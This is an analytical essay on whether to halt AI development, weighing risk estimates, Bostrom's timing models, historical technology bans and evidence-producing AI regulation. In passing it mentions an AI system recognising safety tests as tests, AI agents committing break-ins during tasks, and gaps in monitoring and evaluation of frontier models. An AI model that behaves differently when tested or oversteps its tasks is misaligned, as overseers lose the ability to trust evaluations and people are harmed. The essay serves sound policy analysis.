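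The value of a halt depends on how much it would change p(doom), so the sum uses that change rather than p(doom) itself. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. One thinks a year's halt would give researchers time to lower it to 10%, a gain of 4 years of world welfare if only living people count. The other thinks a halt would give less careful developers the lead and raise the chance to 22%, a loss of 0.8 years. The first should support the halt and the second should oppose it, even though they agree about the danger.

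A halt can also have value even if it only postpones disaster. Someone who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone expects no benefits from it, so she sees no loss in waiting. In her view, each year of delay gives eight billion people another year of life, even if the danger is just as great when the halt ends. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 20% expects a year's delay to give each person a fifth of a year, which is more than the smaller loss in the table but only a tenth of the larger one.

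This explains why Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a halt with no end date. Their certainty matters because anyone who accepts the conditional claim no longer has to weigh the danger of superintelligence against its benefits. Someone who accepts it on weak evidence may therefore never compare the two before supporting a policy that gives up a great deal.

### Can anyone trust the probabilities?

All the numbers in the table are assumptions. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the estimates in the real debate are hardly better. They point out that forecasters of AI extinction have neither records of similar events, as car insurers do, nor a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. The forecasters have only their own judgment to rely on, and Narayanan and Kapoor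 call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster was better. A forecaster could therefore overestimate every one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000 and still have an excellent record.

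In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. Few people on either side changed their minds.

How much this gap matters depends on the other numbers. Suppose a one-year halt would reduce the danger by a tenth, which is 0.3 percentage points on the experts' median and 0.038 on the forecasters'. If a catastrophe means a loss of 40 years and the delay a loss of 0.05, the halt is worthwhile on the experts' figure but not on the forecasters'. If the delay means a loss of 2 years instead, the halt isn't worthwhile on either figure. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 years and the delay a loss of 0.05, it is worthwhile on both. People who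 argue only about the probability may therefore not notice that they mainly disagree about the size of these losses.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government owes people reasons when it limits their freedom, and that it shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore put the burden of evidence on anyone who wants to restrict AI, and they recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Cowen shares their concern about limiting freedom. The summary in his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) says he finds people who worry about AI too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of a risk that is far from certain.

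But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would make it worse. The reader added that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. Both points are right. Estimates of AI's benefits also lack past cases to draw on, since no machine has ever cured ageing. Anyone who rejects guesses about extinction should be just as strict about guesses of what would be lost in a halt.

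Another reader used asteroids to show why p(doom) alone can't guide policy. The chance that an asteroid destroys humanity may be tiny partly because people would try to deflect it, so the low chance is no reason to stop preparing to do that.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns that an average like this is misleading when people are unsure of the risk by several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is fairly safe, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is very dangerous, with a 30% risk. The average risk is about 3%, which is far from the risk in either case. Research that could reveal which case is true would be extremely valuable, because people could then halt a very dangerous technology or go ahead with a fairly safe one.

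### Uncertainty is not safety

Cowen draws a different lesson from uncertainty, and thinks that society should "take the plunge" with AI. He says that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

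In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander accuses Cowen of arguing that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

Alexander considers several ways to rescue Cowen's argument. One is that no invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the next one probably won't. He replies that more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, which would suggest that a more intelligent successor nearly always wins. Neither comparison is clearly the right one. The record of past inventions is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since nobody would be alive to study an invention that had killed everyone.

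Being one of a hundred possible outcomes doesn't give extinction a 1% chance, because people can make that number as small as they like by inventing more harmless scenarios. If aliens were on their way to Earth, for example, they might want to study humanity, convert it or buy uranium, but listing these possibilities wouldn't make an attack less likely.

Alexander also rejects treating a danger as zero until somebody proves it exists. He recalls doctors saying early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people. Nobody had yet done the studies, so the lack of evidence was little reason to think it couldn't.

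Alexander's own advice about total uncertainty isn't much better. He says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50%. But a person who knew nothing about superintelligence would then have to give 50% each to the claims that it will kill everyone, that it will enslave everyone, and that it will leave for another galaxy. These probabilities can't all be right, because at most one of the three could happen. Alexander doesn't rely on this rule for his own estimate, which was 33% at the time and, he says, came from long thought about the subject.

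Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason to expect safety. But he deals only briefly with Cowen's other argument, that no safe option exists. Cowen thinks the long calm Americans have lived through is ending anyway, because of war and rivalry as well as technology. He expects China to lead if the United States holds back, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. This is a better argument because it compares AI with a realistic alternative. But it depends on forecasts about China, diplomacy and the benefits of AI, which are hard to reconcile with Cowen's claim that nobody can predict such things.

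### Tiny chances of vast losses

If a large enough loss can justify a halt at any probability, anyone who describes a large enough catastrophe could justify halting any technology. Suppose that extinction would lose a billion years of world welfare because of all the people who might otherwise live. A one-year halt that sacrificed 2 years of world welfare would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 500 million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can make the reward large enough to outweigh the doubt.

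Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in some people's reasoning about AI. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the stakes are infinite. They worry that officials who accepted without question a 1% risk to billions of lives would feel obliged to consider stopping AI development altogether.

Price answers that nobody is relying on tiny probabilities here, because the estimates for AI are "very far from tiny". Even the forecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260. This is a good reason to give AI serious attention but a weaker reason to halt it, because a particular halt can have a tiny effect on a large danger. Few people could say whether a two-week pause at one company would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million or raise it by as much. Multiplying such a guess by a billion years would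 turn a small error into an enormous one, and the result could easily have the wrong sign.

### Bostrom's dangerous operation

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, has since made the most detailed attempt to estimate the harm done by waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he objects to comparing the building of superintelligence to Russian roulette, and compares it instead to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could cure nearly everything that kills them.

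He begins with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

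This is true for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The limit also depends on how much people value distant years. If each year is worth 3% less to a person than the one before, as Bostrom assumes in a later version, the limit for a gain to 1,400 years falls from 97% to about 44%.

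A choice between "now" and "never" also doesn't fit most real debates, since people could wait and build a safer system later. Bostrom's next model includes that option. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but people keep dying in the meantime. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated without discounting future years.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
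|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

These results support rushing less than the 97% figure does. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks research could halve it every year should wait more than two and a half years. Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the launch safer, and if research works very quickly, people don't need to wait long. Waits are longest when the risk is large and falls slowly. If the risk is 99% and research makes no progress, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

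Changing the assumptions can also reverse the result. With a 50% risk and no progress in safety, the best choice under the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is never to launch. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once. A government would need to be very sure of the assumptions before basing a decision on a model like this.

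Bostrom's most important assumption is that only people alive today count. In 2003, he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded instead that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He treats the newer paper's standpoint as only one part of a larger moral view and has left the effect on future people for other work.

Critics on the LessWrong page for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought this assumption all but guaranteed the result. One wrote that if people may gamble almost anything for immortality, and only AI can provide it, the conclusion follows without any modelling. Another pointed out that living people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. That may describe governments accurately, but it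 doesn't show that they are right, and a person can care less about future people than about living ones and still care whether any exist.

Other readers noted that AI might do worse than kill people, for example by letting a few powerful people dominate everyone else forever. Ordinary medical research might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer wait worthwhile, because people would lose less by waiting.

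Even when future generations are counted, some risk from launching AI can be acceptable, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against those other dangers, which a successful launch might reduce. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept even larger risks. If the people in charge of AI think that way, they may launch it earlier than would be best for everyone else.

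People also differ in how much they would lose by waiting. A healthy child would lose very little from a ten-year halt, but a woman of 85 might not live to see it end. Bostrom argues that policies that give priority to the sick, the old and the poor should favour an earlier launch. He also describes how a halt could become permanent without anyone intending it. If the people in power are always healthy enough to wait a few more decades, each new group of leaders may choose another delay. Such repeated delays would be a specific cause of the outdated rules that Thierer worries about. The fixed review date that More proposes would help only if the reviewers were willing to end the halt.

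Bostrom is open to a pause, but he thinks the best time for one is after developers have a system capable of superintelligence and before they use it widely, because researchers could then test the system itself. He expects a pause of months or a few years at that point to do more good than a longer one earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a pause at that point would come too late.

In Bostrom's most realistic model, developers decide how long to wait by testing the system repeatedly. They launch it soon if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A longer halt would then require a series of failed tests, not proof of disaster. The model's hypothetical tests can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they still improve the decision on average. They would be much less useful if the system could recognise them as tests, or if the people in charge launched it regardless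 of the results.

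## What happened when other technologies were halted, or were not?

Governments have often had to decide whether to halt a technology before anyone was sure how dangerous it was. Some of those decisions are now old enough to judge, so they provide a test of the strict rule that nobody should halt a technology without strong evidence of harm.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, the chief chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In 1922 the US surgeon general asked the company whether it had considered the danger to the public, since lead builds up in the body. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quote Midgley's reply. He said the company had thought about it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", but he was confident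 that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant that made its lead additive died within days of each other, and another 35 had severe symptoms of lead poisoning. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the surgeon general called a conference.

Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed it was an actual danger to the public. Until then, he said, such a useful product should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinion". The medical director of a New York hospital proposed the opposite rule, keeping the petrol off the market until somebody had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

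Kehoe's rule won. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) explains that the critics had little evidence and that most of the data at the conference came from industry. A committee of seven experts reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban at present. But it also warned that wider use might cause chronic diseases that take years to appear, and said the research must continue. The Public Health Service refused to pay for more research and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry. The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory, which by his own account became the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

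For about forty years, critics had to prove that leaded petrol was harmful while the industry controlled most of the research that could have proved it. Kehoe had treated the usual lead levels in Americans' bodies as normal, but in 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that they were at least 100 times the natural level. By the early 1970s Americans were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year in petrol.

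*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which nearly 80% of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. American health officials now recommend action at 3.5 micrograms. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* includes an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points, or roughly two and a half points each. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in 2021. The United Nations estimates that ending its use worldwide prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021).

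Nobody in 1925 could have produced these figures. But the looser rule, which weighs expected harm against expected benefit, would probably still have kept leaded petrol off the market. Lead was a known poison, and workers had died. Needleman and Gee say an alcohol additive worked equally well and that experts considered it cleaner. Drivers could have used the alcohol additive while independent scientists studied the lead.

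### Asbestos

People had strong evidence against asbestos much earlier in its history. In 1898 British factory inspectors reported that its dust was doing harm. In 1930 Edward Merewether and Charles Price reported that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but only for part of the industry. The epidemiologist Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, and in 1960 researchers in South Africa described a rare cancer in people who had merely lived near the mines. Britain did not ban every kind of asbestos until 1999.

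Manufacturers helped cause the delay. Needleman and Gee note that early studies of asbestos workers replaced "cancer" with less familiar words, such as "tumour", at the manufacturers' request. Nriagu adds that the industry adopted its own version of Kehoe's rule.

The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989 after ten years of work. A federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991. By then nobody seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer, but the judges held that the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to workplace exposure to asbestos.

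Asbestos is therefore weaker evidence against the strict rule than lead is, because a government following the rule could have acted decisively by the 1960s. But it does show how much harm waiting can do when a disease takes decades to develop. Many of the people now dying from asbestos inhaled the dust before their country banned it, so the ban came too late to protect them.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

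In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Germany had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity, and planned to close the last of them in the 2030s. After huge protests, the government closed eight almost immediately and brought forward the deadline for the rest to 2022, without requiring evidence that German reactors had become more dangerous.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from 2010 to 2017 to estimate how much electricity each German power plant would have produced if the closed nuclear plants had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). Jarvis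 and colleagues put the total cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from these deaths. Even the highest estimates of the benefits from a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste were far below that cost.

Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the version they published in 2022, roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the first figure. The 1,100 deaths come from the earlier version and may be too high. WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, estimates a total of 24,000 early deaths in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). All of these estimates would be lower if the phase-out also led Germany to build more wind and solar power.

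The conclusion holds even if the estimated death toll is much too high. If the closures cause 1,100 deaths a year, they save lives overall only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had an accident that killed 10,000 people about every nine years. If the closures cause a quarter as many deaths, the reactors would have to have had such an accident about every 36 years. No German reactor had come close to one in half a century.

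Like America's mistake over lead, Germany's led to polluted air that shortened lives, and hardly any victim or family could identify the cause. In Germany, though, the pollution came from what replaced the halted technology, nuclear power. In 2015 more than 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out.

### Golden Rice

The harm caused by a restriction is harder to estimate when the technology also had other problems. Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within twelve months. Scientists announced the first version of the rice in 2000. Nobody had shown that it harmed anyone, but its developers had to convince regulators that it was safe before farmers could grow it.

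In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve golden rice for commercial planting. In April 2024 a Philippine appeals court revoked the permit until government agencies could supply proof of safety. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that opposition to the rice had caused the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade.

That estimate holds only if the rice was ready to plant in the early 2000s, which critics dispute. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a version with much more appeared in 2005. In 2016 the researchers Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued that activists were not the main obstacle, because the rice had yielded less than local varieties in trials. The breeders eventually abandoned one of their main lines because the inserted genes had disrupted the plant's growth.

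Supporters reply that regulation made such setbacks worse. Regulators assess each genetically modified line separately, so developers commit to one early and lose years if it fails. Both explanations are probably partly true, and nobody has convincingly shown how much of the delay each explains. Restrictions on Golden Rice very likely caused some children to go blind or die, but 1.4 million lost life-years is too much to blame on its opponents alone.

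### The recombinant DNA pause

Restrictions can also be brief and impose little burden. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The bacterium they usually used was related to one that lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and spread.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the possible danger. As far as anyone knows, other researchers complied.

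The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, joined by lawyers and journalists. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so they could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the American research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. By 1982 a company was selling human insulin made by modified bacteria.

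The fear proved largely unfounded. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to see the whole episode as a mistake, and the rules delayed some research for years. But Berg and his colleagues could not have known the outcome. The pause itself lasted about seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment, a modest sacrifice for time to work out how to test the danger safely.

### The Montreal Protocol

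Midgley also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, much as Kehoe had promised for lead.

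The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, where they were easy to replace, but allowed other uses. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the hole. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and all parties to review the science at least every four years. Stronger evidence soon followed, and governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely.

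The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 onwards prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. One group of replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop producing CFCs, whereas Ethyl went on defending lead for decades after Kehoe made a very similar promise. DuPont had substitutes to sell, which made its promise easier to keep. Independent scientists were also measuring the ozone layer from the ground, aircraft and satellites, so DuPont could not control what people learned about it.

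### Counting the false alarms

A few famous cases can't show how often caution turns out to be unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner looked for a more systematic answer in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency. The agency's earlier volume of case studies covered only warnings that people ignored. The agency had invited industry to suggest cases of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

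Hansen and Tickner searched publications and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm or excessive regulation, most of them from four works. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and scientists later had high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

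| Verdict by Hansen and Tickner | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists do not yet know | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government took action | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

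Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their review does show that many complaints about needless regulation are wrong, since its list of supposed false alarms includes global warming and the hole in the ozone layer. But it doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautions are unnecessary. Estimating that would require a representative sample of precautions, and Hansen and Tickner sampled complaints, which writers had chosen for their own reasons. A promising technology that a company abandoned for fear of regulators may never have appeared in those writers' books. The early rules on recombinant DNA, one of the best-known candidates for a false alarm, have no entry of their own in the list.

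The definition also keeps the count of false alarms low. Once a government has banned something, few people have a reason to pay for research that might clear it, so a false alarm can stay in the "do not yet know" category indefinitely. Anyone who alleges a false alarm has to prove that there is no danger, which is nearly as hard as what Kehoe demanded of his critics. If half of the 32 undecided cases involved needless government action, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20.

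In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) makes a similar complaint about an earlier publication of the same review. He says the reviewers called highly uncertain risks "real" on questionable grounds, for example by treating a statistical association as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms would still be few.

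Two of the four false alarms involved no restrictions. In 1971 American officials feared that a crop disease would return and destroy much of the maize harvest, so they had farmers plant extra. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came. After vaccinating about 40 million people, it stopped because of reports of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic.

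Under Hansen and Tickner's method, a restriction can't count as a false alarm if the technology has any substantial risk, and this is the method's most serious gap for a decision about halting a technology. They argue persuasively that fear of accidents did not by itself stop the building of American nuclear plants. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had postponed 122 of 191 projects and cancelled nine, largely because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity. But under this method, Germany's nuclear phase-out would not count as a false alarm even if it killed far more people than it saved. AI clearly does some harm, so a halt to AI could never be a false alarm in this sense, however much people lost by it.

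### How far the comparison with AI goes

The strict rule does badly in most of these cases. It helped keep leaded petrol on sale for half a century, and it would have ruled out the recombinant DNA pause and the first limits on CFCs. It would have kept Germany's reactors open, but so would the looser rule, if people had counted the deaths from coal. But the looser rule is easier to apply in hindsight. In 1925 nobody could estimate how much harm leaded petrol would do, just as nobody today can estimate how much harm superintelligence would do.

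Leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs all did visible harm while people could still respond. Workers died before cars had spread lead through every city, and the ozone hole opened over a nearly uninhabited continent. Some of the damage was also reversible. Children's blood lead fell quickly as countries phased out leaded petrol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. After human extinction, nobody would be left to tighten the rules. The attack on Hugging Face may be a warning like the workers' deaths in New Jersey, but only if weaker systems fail in ways that help people predict how a superintelligence would fail. Barnett and colleagues expect this, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not.

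Recombinant DNA is the closest precedent, because scientists feared something that could copy itself and couldn't be taken back once released, and they stopped before it had hurt anyone. But stopping was easy for them because they were a small community, mostly working with public money, and they could check whether their fears were justified by using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. AI companies have vast investments to protect, and nobody knows how much we can learn about a strong AI by testing a weak one.

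A halt to AI would also give up more benefits than a ban on a petrol additive. Lead had one purpose in petrol, and manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs in most of their uses. AI is useful in almost every kind of intellectual work, and nothing else offers the same range of benefits. As with Germany's reactors, the effect of a halt would also depend heavily on what replaced the technology. The replacement might be models from less careful developers.

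The contrast between lead and CFCs matters for AI even to someone who thinks extinction very unlikely. Kehoe and DuPont both offered to stop if somebody produced evidence of harm, but outsiders could collect that evidence only for CFCs. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, and they can keep it from the public, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

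## What can be done about AI before the evidence is strong?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while much of the evidence is missing or privately held. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly. A government that acts early may get stuck with ineffective rules, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no particular policy.

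Waiting doesn't always produce strong evidence, either. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they would be little help to someone making a weapon. But passing them doesn't show that the models would be much help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but said in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (February 2026) that the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

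A halt would give researchers time to catch up, but people who reject one can choose much less burdensome measures. Some require companies to produce the missing evidence, some take effect only when a model shows a dangerous ability, and others limit the damage whatever AI turns out to do.

### Rules that produce evidence

Most of what the public knows about AI's risks comes from the companies that build it, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A government can change that by requiring companies to test their models, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their work.

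Tests of AI ability become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report of that month, notes that models now score so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests can't show how much better the next model is. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to stop people using its models to make known chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and no test of a model's abilities would have revealed it.

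Incident reports show what models do in real use, but only if companies notice the incidents and report them promptly. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach four weeks before it told Australia. California's 2025 law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in at a statistics website might not qualify. Regulators also need to know how many tasks the agents performed, because 20 break-ins in a thousand tasks would be far more worrying than 20 in a billion.

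Outside evaluators can catch weak reasoning that the public cannot check. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim, though METR did not conclude that the risk was high.

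So far, the companies have largely set the terms of this access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators got about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, and the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something. Anthropic redacted so much on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious concern, but a law could address it by letting evaluators show the redacted evidence to a regulator in confidence.

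It also matters who pays for safety evaluations. METR takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please that developer, as credit-rating agencies did when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities before 2008.

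More information can weaken a regulator. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. A regulator therefore needs enough expert staff to read the information it requests.

Amodei has argued for starting with transparency laws, which would supply the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this is too slow for his own timeline, because he expected powerful AI within one or two years and governments take a long time to write laws. A legislature could save some of that time by deciding in advance what it will do if the evidence shows serious risks.

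### Commitments that wait for a trigger

Anthropic tried if-then commitments in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company listed dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and promised stricter safeguards if a model showed them. If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about whether a danger will ever arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

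The commitments led Anthropic to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Models clearly came close to some of them, but nobody could say for certain whether they had crossed them. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case for action.

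Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how hard such triggers are to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline rate. In this second case, it must also be plausible that AI doing the research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

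Almost every part of this definition requires judgement. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have improved without AI's help, and new staff and extra chips speed up research too. Anthropic reworded the policy in April 2026 because some readers thought "twice as fast" meant doubling researchers' productivity. Two months earlier, the company had said that ruling out that a previous version of the threshold had been crossed was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked.

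In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

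METR's later estimate of the speed-up ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the threshold had already been passed. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than anything it had observed in current models. The two statements are compatible because the first was about a single model and the second was about a trend.

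Acting on an expectation makes sense because the measurements arrive late. Suppose AI's effect on the speed of research doubles every six months, and the data take four months to come in. By the time the data show a factor of 2, the true factor is about 3.2. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

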